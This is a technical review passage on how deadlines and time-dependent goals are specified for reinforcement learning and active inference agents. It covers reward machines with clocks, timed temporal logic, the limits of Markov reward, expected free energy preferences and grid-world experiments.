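Gymnasium, the maintained successor to the OpenAI Gym toolkit that Pardo and colleagues used, makes it easier to distinguish the end of a task from a time-out by reporting them as separate signals, though the learning algorithm still has to use them correctly. Recent work on timed goals generally includes the time in the state. For example, *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines a state that records the environment, each agent's progress towards its goal and the number of steps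 so far.

### Reward machines and their clocks

An agent often needs less memory than a step counter to pursue its goal. A robot that must fetch coffee and take it to an office needs to know whether it has the coffee, but not the time. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes such goals with a small set of stages, rules for moving between them, and a reward function for each stage.

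The coffee task has two stages. In the first, picking up the coffee starts the second stage, and entering the office does nothing. In the second, entering the office earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on one of the building's decorations ends the task without reward in either stage. The reward for entering the office depends on whether the robot has already picked up the coffee, so it isn't Markov if the state is only the robot's location. Adding the stage to the state makes it Markov.

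The stages can also speed up learning. After each move, the learner can calculate what would have happened if it had been at a different stage. A robot that wanders into the office without coffee therefore learns the way there, which it can use once it has the coffee.

Reward machines have a finite number of stages, so they can't count without limit. They can count to a fixed number by using one stage per count, which makes a deadline possible but clumsy. Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *About Time*, add clocks that the rules can check and reset. In their taxi example, a clock $y$ enforces a deadline for picking up a passenger:

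$$\text{waiting} \;\xrightarrow{\;\text{pickup},\;\; y \,\le\, 14\;}\; \text{carrying}.$$

If the pickup comes at 15, this rule doesn't apply, and the machine can't move on to the stage that rewards the drop-off. Designers can also penalize or reward each unit of delay, as Roy and colleagues do to make the taxi drive slowly.

For clocks that count whole steps, a designer can add the readings to the state and treat all readings above the largest number in the rules as the same. If that number is 14, a clock has 16 distinct readings (0 to 14 and "later"), whether the episode lasts 20 steps or 1,000. The number of combinations therefore depends on the latest deadline and the number of clocks. Two clocks have 256 combinations, or just over 20,000 if the designer measures time in tenths of a unit.

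In continuous time, there may be no best policy. Suppose the agent must wait for longer than zero seconds and loses reward for every moment it waits. Whatever wait it chooses, a wait half as long would be better. Roy and colleagues therefore look for policies that come within a small margin of the best possible value.

### Writing a deadline in temporal logic

Temporal logic describes which sequences of events count as success, and software can translate the description into a machine that tracks progress. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*, use a version whose operators carry time intervals. The formula $\Diamond_I\,\phi$ means that $\phi$ is true at some step whose distance from now lies in the interval $I$, and $\Box_I\,\phi$ means that it is true at all such steps. The courier's deadline, with a condition to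 protect the fresh paint on the centre tile, is

$$\Diamond_{[0,4]}\,\text{door} \;\wedge\; \Box_{[0,4]}\,\neg\,\text{centre}.$$

The formula $\Diamond_{[4,4]}\,\text{door}$ requires the agent to be at the door at exactly step 4, and $\text{top}\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{bell}$ requires it to stay in the top row until a bell rings, where $\mathcal{U}$ means "until".

Under the standard definition, "until" also requires the bell to ring eventually. A robot would therefore fail if it kept waiting and the bell never rang, and it would have a reason to ring the bell itself if it could. A designer who doesn't want this can use a weaker "until" that also allows waiting forever.

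Wang and colleagues tested robots on grids where a move went sideways one time in five. On a ten-by-ten grid, the robot had to visit one cell between steps 10 and 15 and another between steps 25 and 30, using a position sensor that was wrong 10% of the time. It succeeded in about 90% of trials. Timed logic defines success precisely but can't guarantee it when moves are uncertain. All the intervals share a single clock, which makes it hard to express goals whose time windows start from different events.

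Even experts can write a formula that means something else. On a smaller grid, the robot had to visit cell $a$ between steps 5 and 10 and cell $b$ between steps 15 and 20. Wang and colleagues write this as

$$\Box\Diamond_{[5,10]}\,a \;\wedge\; \Box\Diamond_{[15,20]}\,b.$$

Under the paper's definitions, the box applies the requirement again at every step, so from step 5 on the robot would have to visit $a$ at least once in every six steps, forever. In the paper's simulation, a revisit outside the permitted window counts as a failure. The formula without the boxes is much closer to the simulated task.

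An agent usually needs to track its situation, its progress and the time to learn such a goal. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for goals with a time bound. Adalat and colleagues give a reward of 1 at the end of an episode if the goal is met and 0 otherwise, so the average reward equals the probability of success. Translating a formula into a machine that tracks progress can take doubly exponential time in the worst case, but they report that existing tools translate typical goals in milliseconds.

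### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A designer cannot always avoid this extra memory by choosing the rewards cleverly. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of the sequences of states and actions an agent might produce. For each, it proves that there are tasks, in some environments, that no Markov reward over the given states can express.

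"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives the example of a grid on which an agent should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward can make the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

A version of another of their examples shows the reason more clearly. Suppose a robot alternates between a kitchen and a hall, regardless of its actions, and can sweep or mop in each. Its owner wants it to sweep one room and mop the other but doesn't mind which. Let $K_s$ and $K_m$ be the total discounted rewards from always sweeping and always mopping the kitchen, and let $H_s$ and $H_m$ be the same totals for the hall.

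- The acceptable policies are worth $K_s + H_m$ and $K_m + H_s$.
- The unacceptable ones are worth $K_s + H_s$ and $K_m + H_m$.

Each pair adds up to the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both be worth more than the unacceptable ones. If the owner rewarded only one acceptable policy, such as sweeping the kitchen and mopping the hall, the robot would lose the choice between acceptable policies that the owner meant it to have.

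A clock wouldn't help, because the totals for the kitchen and the hall would still add up separately. The robot has to remember what it did in the last room. If the state includes that, a reward of 1 for doing something different each time expresses the task. A robot that should always move in the same direction also needs to remember its last move.

These tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly all their settings some of the sets had no suitable reward. The proportion with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Some sets still have no suitable reward even if the designer can also choose the discount factor.

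They also give an efficient test that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. The test assumes a finite environment whose workings the designer knows exactly. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that their impossibility proof relies on counterexamples, and derives exact conditions for three other classes of task, including those with several objectives or an attitude to risk.

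Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single reward function that suits both. A designer who doesn't know which building a robot will work in may therefore be unable to write its reward function in advance.

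## How does active inference express preferences over time?

An active inference agent has a preference distribution instead of rewards and compares plans by their expected free energy. The form of the distribution determines how much later steps count and whether the preferred state changes over time.

### How the agent scores a plan

The agent works from a model with four parts, labelled A to D. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) gives a plain account of what each one does. For the courier robot they could be:

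- D is the agent's belief about where it starts, which is the top left tile.
- B gives the probability of each next state after each action. For example, "right" might move the robot one tile with probability 0.8 and leave it in place, wheels slipping, with probability 0.2.
- A gives the probability of each observation in each state, such as how often a position sensor shows the correct tile.
- C contains the preferences.

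From D and B the agent can predict where a plan leads. If the plan starts with "right, right", the robot will be in the top right tile after two moves with probability 0.64, in the top middle with probability 0.32, and still at the start with probability 0.04. Write $Q(S_t \mid \pi)$ for this prediction at step $t$ under plan $\pi$, and $P^*(S_t)$ for the preference distribution at that step. The expected free energy of the plan, as Torresan and colleagues define it, is a sum over the steps ahead:

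$$G(\pi) = \sum_t \Big( \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(S_t \mid \pi) \,\|\, P^*(S_t)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(S_t \mid \pi)}\big[\mathrm{H}[P(O_t \mid S_t)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \text{novelty}_t \Big).$$

Lower scores are better.

Risk measures how far the predicted states are from the preferred ones. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_s Q(s) \ln \frac{Q(s)}{P^*(s)}$, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. Suppose the designer puts 92% of the probability on the door and 1% on each of the other eight tiles. If a plan is certain to put the robot at the door at a given step, its risk for that step is $\ln(1/0.92)$, about 0.08. If it is certain to put the robot on one particular other tile, the risk is $\ln(1/0.01)$, about 4.6.

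Ambiguity measures how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew its state. $\mathrm{H}$ stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a tile is so dark that the sensor is equally likely to show either of two readings, its ambiguity is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If two routes are otherwise equally good, the agent takes the better lit one.

Novelty is how much the agent expects to learn about its model, meaning the probabilities in A and B. A robot that has never moved down from the centre tile expects to learn something by making that move, and the bonus shrinks as it repeats the move. Ambiguity doesn't shrink this way. The dark tile stays ambiguous even when the agent knows exactly how unreliable its sensor is there.

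In the standard scheme, the agent gives each plan a probability proportional to $e^{-G(\pi)}$. It then adds up the probabilities of all plans that start with the same action, takes the action with the highest total, and plans again after the next observation.

### One distribution for the whole task or one for each step

The designer chooses whether $P^*(S_t)$ is hard, with nearly all the probability on one state, or soft, with the probability spread over several. The designer also chooses whether to keep it the same at every step or vary it from step to step. Torresan and colleagues call varying it goal shaping. Together, these choices give four specifications for the courier.

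| | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Same at every step | 92% on the door, 1% on each other tile | 33% on the door, 16% on each tile next to it, and so on down to 2% on the start |
| Different at each step | 92% on the top middle tile at step 1, the top right at step 2, the right middle at step 3 and the door at step 4 | The same four tiles in the same order, with less probability on a tile the further it is from that step's target |

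Suppose that moves never fail and that plans are compared only by risk. With the hard, unchanging preference, the six plans that reach the door tie at a total risk of about 13.9, because in each one the robot spends three steps away from the door. With a hard preference for each step, the plan "right, right, down, down" has a risk of 0.33 and the next best plan has 4.9, so the designer has in effect chosen the route.

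The soft preference in the table halves the probability with each tile of distance from the door. Each tile of progress therefore lowers the risk by 0.69, so the agent can detect that it is getting closer. But a robot at the door still has a risk of 1.1, because a distribution that puts all its probability on one tile can't match one spread over several.

A preference can also cover whole paths. *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (2022) defines an agent by a model of the paths it expects and a model of the paths it prefers. A preference over paths can express the cleaning task that Markov rewards could not express, in which a robot should sweep one room and mop the other. The designer puts half the probability on each acceptable combination. Separate distributions for the two rooms would each give half to sweeping and half to mopping, which wouldn't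 distinguish the acceptable combinations from sweeping both rooms or mopping both.

A distribution over whole paths needs many more numbers than separate distributions for each step. Four steps on nine tiles give 6,561 possible paths, but the separate distributions need only 36 numbers. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) describes scoring the steps separately as an approximation that is much easier to compute.

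### A preference that weakens with time

A separate distribution for each step lets the designer make an outcome worth less the later it comes. The designer can write these preferences as a matrix of scores, with a row for each outcome and a column for each step. Suppose the courier has six moves and can deliver its parcel at step 4, 5 or 6.

| Outcome | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
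| Delivers at this step | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Doesn't deliver at this step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We turn a column of scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Delivery then has a probability of 98% at step 4, 88% at step 5 and 73% at step 6. If the outcomes are certain, the total risk is 3.5 for a plan that delivers at step 4, 5.5 for step 5 and 6.5 for step 6. The risks for steps 5 and 6 are 2 and 3 higher than for step 4, which exactly matches the differences in their scores.

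These scores halve at every step, like a reward of 4 with a discount factor of 0.5. The designer could also choose scores that no constant discount factor produces, such as 4, 4, 0 for a deadline at step 5. The agent keeps to its plans as long as each column belongs to a fixed step of the episode. If the agent instead starts again from the first column at every decision, it could reverse its earlier plans, as in hyperbolic discounting, unless the scores shrink by a constant ratio.

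Unlike a discount factor, a weakening preference in the matrix shrinks the value of delivering but leaves ambiguity and novelty at full strength. Suppose the courier could skip the delivery and inspect an unfamiliar corridor for a novelty of 1.5. Delivery would score higher at step 4, when it is worth 4, but the corridor would score higher at step 6, when delivery is worth only 1. To discount information as well, the designer would have to multiply the whole score for each step by the discount factor.

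Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, claim that discounting emerges by itself because an agent's predictions about the distant future are less precise. They are partly right. If the courier's wheels slip often enough, different plans may lead to much the same predicted spread of positions, and the late steps then hardly affect the choice between plans. But where moves never fail, the prediction for step 100 is as precise as the one for step 1, and nothing is discounted. Because the effect depends on uncertainty, it can't replace a preference for early delivery.

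### Turning rewards into preferences

A designer who already has a reward function $R(s)$ can convert it into a preference distribution:

$$P^*(s) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\beta R(s')}}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strong the preference is. If the door has a reward of 1 and the other tiles have 0, the door gets 25% of the probability at $\beta = 1$, 95% at $\beta = 5$ and 99.96% at $\beta = 10$. Preferences can also be converted back into rewards, because the logarithm of the preference is $\beta$ times the reward plus a constant. Multiplying the probabilities of a path's steps gives the probability of the whole path, which depends in the same way on its total reward.

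Doubling $\beta$ can change what an active inference agent does, because it gives the preference more weight relative to ambiguity and novelty, whereas doubling every reward doesn't change what a reward-maximising agent does. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) uses a similar parameter, $\lambda$, for a task in which each trial either gives a reward or doesn't. Its formula assigns a probability of 88% to getting the reward when $\lambda$ is 1, and 98% when $\lambda$ is 2.

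Matching a distribution differs from maximising a reward even when the agent has nothing to learn. Suppose the designer assigns a preferred probability of 80% to the door and 20% to the shelf. One route always reaches the door, while another reaches the door 80% of the time and the shelf 20%. The reliable route has a risk of 0.22, and the unreliable one has a risk of zero because it matches the preference exactly. The agent therefore takes the unreliable route, although the door is the better place to be. It switches to the reliable route only if the designer assigns more than about 92% to the door.

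The reason is that risk can be split into two parts:

$$\text{risk} = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[-\ln P^*(s)\big] - \mathrm{H}[Q].$$

The expected value is low when the agent expects to be in preferred states, so minimising it corresponds to maximising reward. The entropy term $\mathrm{H}[Q]$ favours a wide spread of predicted states, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping options open. As $\beta$ grows, the reward term dominates, and entropy only affects the choice between options with equal expected reward.

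### When does the agent collect as much reward as possible?

Da Costa and colleagues ask when an active inference agent acts as well as backward induction, which finds the best policy by working back from the last step. They assume a task with a finite number of steps and no discounting, and an agent that knows the rewards and how its actions affect the environment. The agent's preferences are exponentiated rewards in the limit where $\beta$ goes to infinity. If the agent can't observe its state directly, it must infer that state exactly.

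Under these conditions, they prove that the standard scheme chooses an optimal action when the planning horizon is one step. They argue that this guarantee fails for longer horizons because the agent scores fixed sequences of actions, including ones it would have no reason to continue once it saw what state it was in.

For example, suppose the courier robot can leave its parcel at a depot for a total reward of 0.6 or take a lift that stops at random on one of two floors. Delivering to the customer's door earns 1, but the door is on the left on one floor and on the right on the other. The robot will see which floor it is on when it arrives. The plans "lift, then left" and "lift, then right" each succeed only half the time, so each is worth 0.5 and the standard scheme chooses the depot. An agent that plans to turn left on one floor and right on the other would take the lift and earn 1 every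 time.

The recursive scheme, called sophisticated inference, plans in this way. In a fully observed task, the score of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$G_t(a \mid s) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(s' \mid a, s) \,\|\, P^*(s')\big] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s' \mid a, s)}\Big[\min_{a'} G_{t+1}(a' \mid s')\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The second term assumes that the agent will take the best action in whatever state it reaches. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, this scheme coincides with backward induction and is therefore optimal for any finite horizon.

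The standard scheme can still work over longer horizons. If moves never fail, a fixed plan loses nothing, because the robot learns nothing new on the way. In the limit of large $\beta$, the courier on its nine tiles would still reach the door. At ordinary values of $\beta$, the agent can also favor a worse action because it adds up the probabilities of all plans that share a first action. One excellent plan with a score of 0 contributes 1 to its action's total, while ten mediocre plans with a score of 2 contribute about 1.35 to theirs, so the agent favors the action that begins the mediocre plans.

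The limit also removes much of what distinguishes active inference, because an infinitely strong preference for reward outweighs any value of information. When states are hidden, the published version of sophisticated inference uses approximate beliefs, so how close it comes to the optimum depends on how accurate those beliefs are.

### Planning as a special kind of inference

Active inference treats choosing an action as inference, but ordinary inference is a poor way to plan. If we assume that the courier arrived at the door and infer what probably happened on the way, we would conclude, among other things, that its wheels didn't slip. That conclusion is sound for a successful trip, but no choice of moves can guarantee that the wheels won't slip.

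Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, work out what has to be added. They start from a quantity $F$, the variational free energy, which measures how far the agent's beliefs about the future differ from a model that combines the workings of the environment with exponentiated rewards. Full planning by expected free energy then minimises

$$F + \sum_t \Big( \mathrm{H}[a_t \mid s_{t-1}] - \mathrm{H}[s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_t] + \underbrace{\mathrm{H}[o_t \mid s_t, \theta]}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \underbrace{\big(\mathrm{H}[o_t \mid s_t] - \mathrm{H}[o_t \mid s_t, \theta]\big)}_{\text{novelty}} \Big),$$

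where $a_t$, $s_t$ and $o_t$ are the action, state and observation at step $t$, and $\theta$ stands for unknown facts about the environment, such as its layout. The term $\mathrm{H}[a_t \mid s_{t-1}]$ penalises uncertainty about the action, and it stops the agent from counting on luck that its own choices can't produce. With that term alone, the agent maximises expected reward. The next term, subtracted, gives credit for a spread of outcomes and turns the objective into risk. The last two add the value of information.

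Nuijten and colleagues tested these corrections on three small grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes each. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to avoid hidden holes, and a "scan" action makes all its later observations nearly exact. In RockSample, it can check whether a rock is good before sampling it, but each check gives only one noisy reading. In Wumpus World, it looks for gold among hidden dangers, and a scan sharpens its readings for a single step.

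| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Expected reward only | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk only | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Older method without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In Frozen Lake, scanning reduces ambiguity for the rest of the episode, so the older method also learned to scan. In RockSample, the agent benefits from checking a rock only by learning about that rock. Agents using the methods without novelty all went straight to the exit for a reward of 1, while the agent using the full method collected 98.7% of the good rocks.

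These results show what each term does within this family of methods, but not that an agent needs a separate novelty term to value information. RockSample is a standard benchmark for planners that maximise reward under uncertainty, and such a planner can value a check because it leads to reward. The new method is also not guaranteed to converge, and Nuijten and colleagues had to adjust one of its settings by hand for each environment.

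### Preferences that the agent learns

An active inference agent can also learn its preferences. In the scheme of Sajid and colleagues, the agent keeps track of the outcomes it reaches and comes to prefer those it reaches often. They tried this in 2019 on a three-by-three frozen lake with a goal and a hole. In one case the agent learned time-dependent preferences, favoring safe tiles for the first three steps and the goal after that. This timing fits a direct route, since the goal was three moves from the start.

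An agent that learns its preferences over time doesn't need a designer to specify them, but this also means that nobody has checked them. If it learns to prefer what it usually does, it can settle into bad habits. For example, an agent that kept falling into a hole could come to prefer falling into it. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that the result may look "reward minimising" from the standpoint of reinforcement learning.

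### Does active inference do without reward?

Sajid and colleagues argue that active inference avoids the difficulty of designing a reward function. Reward is treated as one observation among others, and the agent's preferences, rather than a signal from the environment, determine whether an observation is good. An agent with no preferences still has a reason to act, because it can reduce its uncertainty.

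Experiments by Sajid and colleagues support the last point but also show its limits. On the frozen lake, reaching the goal scored 100. An agent without preferences averaged 50, because it learned as much about the layout from falling into the hole as from finding the goal. An agent that preferred the goal averaged 99.9, and a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, which also tracks its uncertainty, averaged 99.8. When the researchers set the preferences to match various reward functions, these two kinds of agent behaved almost identically.

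The active inference agent did much better when the goal and the hole swapped places from time to time, averaging 98.9 against 64 to 66 for the reinforcement learning agents. Its model included both possible arrangements, so it could infer a swap after one bad episode, while the others had to unlearn what they knew. The advantage seems to come from this model rather than from the absence of a reward function, and Sajid and colleagues accept that a reinforcement learning agent with further design choices might perform similarly.

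Torresan and colleagues reply that choosing a preference distribution is in effect designing a reward function. They point out that larger active inference systems commonly take the reward from a reinforcement learning environment and treat it as the preferred observation. Some researchers openly accept this description. For example, *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021) is subtitled "Designing a Reward with Active Inference".

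*Active Inference with People* (2026) found that an agent's performance also depended on its preferences. The agent used active inference to decide which treatment each participant in an experiment should receive. The study compared three preference settings, with 300 simulated runs of each strategy. Lower settings favoured exploration, and higher ones favoured treatments the agent already expected to work.

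The reply is convincing about specification. Active inference does have a built-in reason to seek information, and it doesn't need the environment to supply a reward. But a courier that prefers only to reach the door has no more reason to avoid ruining the fresh paint on the centre tile than one rewarded only for reaching the door. The designer of the active inference courier also has to decide how strong the preference should be, because that determines how much information the robot will gather before it delivers the parcel.

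## Is a final goal state enough for an active inference agent?

If a designer gives the courier robot only a preference for the door, the robot has to find the route itself. It may fail because it doesn't plan far enough ahead to reach the door. It may also find a plan that reaches the door but give a better score to one that doesn't, even on a grid of nine tiles.

### Forty agents on nine tiles

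Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents with each of the four kinds of preference: hard or soft, and either the same at every step or different at each step (goal shaping). Each agent ran 200 episodes of five steps, including the starting position, so it had four moves to reach the door. Moves never failed and the agent always knew which tile it was on, but it had to learn where each move led. It kept no record of its moves and had to use the tiles it had visited to infer which plan it had been following.

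| Preference | How many agents reached the door |
|---|---|
| Hard, different at each step | All ten in every episode from the 8th on |
| Soft, different at each step | Usually all ten after the early episodes, but fewer in several later ones |
| Same at every step, hard or soft | At least 60% in most episodes, after a sharp drop and recovery near episode 50 |

Without goal shaping, the soft-goal agents were at the door 15% of the time and the hard-goal agents 14.2%. The robot can reach the door only on the last of the five steps, so the agents succeeded in about 75% and 71% of episodes, respectively.

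The agents with hard goal shaping had a perfect record, but the designer had in effect chosen their route, so they only had to learn which moves produced the listed tiles. They settled on that route and learned little about the rest of the grid. Soft goal shaping gives a weaker signal because no plan can match its preferences exactly. The risks of all the plans ended up between 2 and 4, with no clear gap between good and bad plans.

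The agents with an unchanging preference made more mistakes, but they learned more about where moves lead and eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this might help if something blocked a path, though they didn't test it.

An experiment this small can show that the form of the preference matters when everything else is the same. The agents scored every plan to the end of the episode, so the failures can't be explained by planning too few steps ahead. But the experiment doesn't show how often such failures would occur in larger or noisier environments. With ten agents of each kind, the difference between 15% and 14.2% may be due to chance.

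### Why an untried plan can beat one that works

The risk term in expected free energy caused the agents without goal shaping to start giving some failing plans better scores than successful ones.

Take the hard preference from before, with 92% on the door and 1% on each other tile. The robot knows from experience that "right, right, down, down" reaches the door. It has never tried the moves in another plan, so it predicts that after each of them it is equally likely to be on any of the nine tiles. The risk of this vague prediction at one step is

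$$\frac{8}{9}\ln\frac{1/9}{0.01} + \frac{1}{9}\ln\frac{1/9}{0.92} \approx 1.9.$$

The risk of a confident prediction was 0.08 at the door and 4.6 on any other tile, so the vague prediction has a much lower risk than each of the three steps a successful plan takes on the way to the door.

| What the designer specifies | Total risk, known successful plan | Total risk, untried plan |
|---|---|---|
| Door preferred at every step | 13.9 | 7.6 |
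| Door preferred at the last step, all tiles equally before that | 6.7 | 1.9 |
| Door preferred at the last step, risk not counted before that | 0.08 | 1.9 |
| A separate preferred tile at each step | 0.3 | 7.6 |

Lower is better, so the untried plan wins in the first two rows.

Preferring all tiles equally, as in the second row, penalizes the robot for being certain of where it will be. A robot that is certain of its tile doesn't match the even spread, so it has a risk of ln 9, about 2.2, at each of these steps, while a robot with no idea where it will be has a risk of zero. A designer might expect equal preferences to let the robot be anywhere on its way to the door, but leaving the route open requires dropping the risk term for the earlier steps.

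The entropy term in risk leads the agent to favor the untried plan. With the door preferred at every step, the expected penalty for being in unpreferred states is 13.9 for the known plan and 16.4 for the untried one, so the known plan would win on this penalty alone. The entropy term then subtracts 8.8 from the untried plan's risk because its outcome is uncertain.

Making the goal hard enough solves the problem, because the penalties grow while the credit stays the same. If the door is preferred at every step, the known plan wins once each other tile has a probability below about one in seven million. A softer goal, which Torresan and colleagues suggest, doesn't help in this calculation. If the preference halves with each tile of distance from the door, the known plan has a total risk of 8.6 and the untried one 1.2, a slightly larger gap than before. If soft-goal agents really did do a little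 better in the experiment, it is more likely because soft goals also favour tiles near the door, which is the other reason Torresan and colleagues give.

The advantage of untried plans shrinks as the agent learns. Suppose the door is preferred at every step and the agent knows where the first two moves of a failing plan lead, but not the last two. The plan's risk is then 13.0, still just below 13.9. If only the last move is unfamiliar, the risk is 15.7 and the agent no longer prefers the plan.

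### What the other terms change

Novelty, the bonus for learning where moves lead, also favours the untried plan. Ambiguity makes no difference here, because the robot always sees which tile it is on.

Torresan and colleagues' agents gave each plan a probability proportional to $e^{-G-F}$, where $G$ is the expected free energy and $F$ measures how badly the plan accounts for the agent's observations. An untried plan makes very uncertain predictions, so it has a high $F$, which lowers its probability. This partly offset the advantage of failing plans, but some failing plans still ended up more probable than successful ones.

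The agents often reached the door anyway because they chose each move by the combined probability of all plans that began with it. The six successful plans all begin with "right" or "down", and together they could outweigh a failing plan that was individually more probable. But in single agents, the probability of wrong moves rose and fell in cycles, and the agent occasionally chose a wrong move because it was slightly more probable than the alternatives. Torresan and colleagues attribute the drops in performance to these episodes.

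When the agent executes a failing plan, it learns where the plan leads, and the plan loses its unfair advantage. In some agents, the probability of these plans declined from about episode 160. Torresan and colleagues therefore describe the effect as an implicit drive to explore, in addition to the novelty bonus. Trying failing plans does little harm in a simulation that resets after four moves, but it would be a bad way to choose plans for a robot that could fall down the stairs.

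### Planning backwards from the goal

If only the goal is marked, an agent has to plan all the way to it, as on the eight-step grid of Paul and colleagues. On a larger map, the agent can't score every plan to the end, because eight actions and 15 steps give about 35 trillion plans. Sophisticated inference, the recursive form of planning, can save work by dropping branches whose probability falls below a threshold, but it may then miss a goal further along one of them.

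In 2023, Paul and colleagues proposed using backward induction to find the goal without searching forwards. The agent starts with the last move and calculates the risk of each action from each state. It turns these scores into action probabilities, with better actions getting higher ones, and moves back one step. There the score of an action is

$$G_t(a \mid s) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(s' \mid s, a) \,\|\, P^*(s')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[G_{t+1}(a' \mid s')\big],$$

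where the average is over the next states and over the actions the agent would probably take in them. (The recursion in the previous section assumed the best next action instead.)

Suppose the courier is two moves from the door and has two moves left. A move towards the door puts it on a tile next to the door, for a risk of 4.6. From there it will almost certainly step onto the door, for an expected score of about 0.2 and a total of 4.8. A move in any other direction puts the door out of reach and scores 9.2. The goal influences choices one step earlier each time the agent repeats this calculation.

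Planning 30 steps ahead this way on a grid of 100 tiles with four actions takes a table of 12,000 entries, while a list of all possible plans would have about $10^{18}$.

Paul and colleagues observe that with a single unchanging goal, the risk at earlier steps doesn't help to solve the task. That is true when the agent knows where its moves lead and can't reach the goal early, because every plan then has the same risk, 4.6, at each step before the last. While the agent is still learning, earlier steps can favour untried moves, as they did on the nine tiles. Backward planning reduces the computation needed for the search but doesn't correct the score.

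### Letting the agent grade the states

The same work also offers a way to keep planning short. The agent starts with a reward signal and learns how desirable each observation is on the way to the goal. After observing $o_t$, receiving a reward $r_t$ and then observing $o_{t+1}$, it updates the desirability $c$:

$$c(o_t) \leftarrow (1-\eta_t)\,c(o_t) + \eta_t\, e^{r_t}\, c(o_{t+1}).$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ falls over time. The agent then turns the values of $c$ into a preference distribution. The rule comes from Z-learning, a method from control theory.

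Suppose the goal has a desirability of 1 and every step has a reward of −0.7. Since $e^{-0.7}$ is about 0.5, desirability roughly halves with each step away from the goal if the agent always takes the shortest route. A tile one step away settles at about 0.5, and a tile two steps away at about 0.25. An agent that looks only one step ahead can then move to the most desirable neighbouring tile. These learned preferences play much the same role as a value function in reinforcement learning. The designer specifies the goal and the reward for each step, and the agent learns the desirability of the tiles in between.

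Paul and colleagues compared both methods with Q-learning and Dyna-Q, two reinforcement learning algorithms from the early 1990s. Dyna-Q also learns a model of the environment and uses it for extra practice. The agents started at random places in mazes of 100 to 900 tiles, about half of which were walls. They received ten points for reaching the goal and a small penalty for each step. In the harder versions, a quarter of the moves and a quarter of the position readings were unreliable.

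The backward planner looked 80 steps ahead and did about as well as Dyna-Q. It did better than Dyna-Q when the goal moved every ten episodes, because it could switch its preference to the new goal as soon as it found it and still use everything it knew about the maze. The agent with learned grades improved over time but didn't match the backward planner, since it looked only one step ahead. It still recovered faster from a change of goal than Q-learning, which did worse than an agent that moved at random.

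Both active inference agents were slower than the random agent in the first few episodes because they were exploring. Averaging over 100 runs makes these results fairly reliable for such mazes. Paul and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the graded preferences by hand, but performance didn't depend much on the exact setting.

### Searching the promising branches

An agent can also search forwards without examining every plan. Champion, Bowman and Grześ (2021), in *Branching Time Active Inference*, tested an agent that builds a tree of possible futures one branch at a time. In each round it follows the branch with the highest value of

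$$-\bar{g} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_b}},$$

adds the next possible actions at the end of that branch, and passes the cost of the best one back up the tree. Here $\bar{g}$ is the average cost found along the branch, $n$ is the number of visits to the point where the branch starts, and $n_b$ is the number of visits to the branch itself. The second term sends the search to neglected branches. With $C = 1$ and ten visits in total, a branch visited once gets a bonus of about 1.5, and one visited nine times gets 0.5.

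In one test, the agent chose among seven actions at each step. Five were obviously bad from the start, and the other two led to paths that looked equally good until the shorter one turned out to be a trap.

| Steps the agent had to look ahead | Possible plans | Standard active inference | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 343 | Solved in 15 seconds | Solved in 0.1 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | Solved in 20 minutes | Solved in 0.2 seconds |
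| 8 | 5,764,801 | Ran out of memory | Solved in 0.8 seconds |

Part of the difference in running time comes from the programming languages, because the standard agent ran in MATLAB and the tree search in C++. But the memory failure comes from storing beliefs for millions of plans. On the hardest version, the tree search found the good path in all 100 runs with 20 rounds of search. With 10 or 15 rounds, it chose correctly only about half the time, no better than guessing between the two paths.

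The search was quick partly because the environment gave the agent so much information. Most branches looked bad immediately, so it could ignore them. An agent that prefers only the final goal state gets no such information until its search happens to reach the goal.

### When graded preferences mislead

Grades can provide those clues, but they can also mislead the agent. In another test, Champion and colleagues' agent had to leave a maze and preferred to observe a short distance to the exit, measured as if there were no walls. In one maze, the agent started on a cell where every available move would take it further from the exit by this measure, so its preferences favored staying put.

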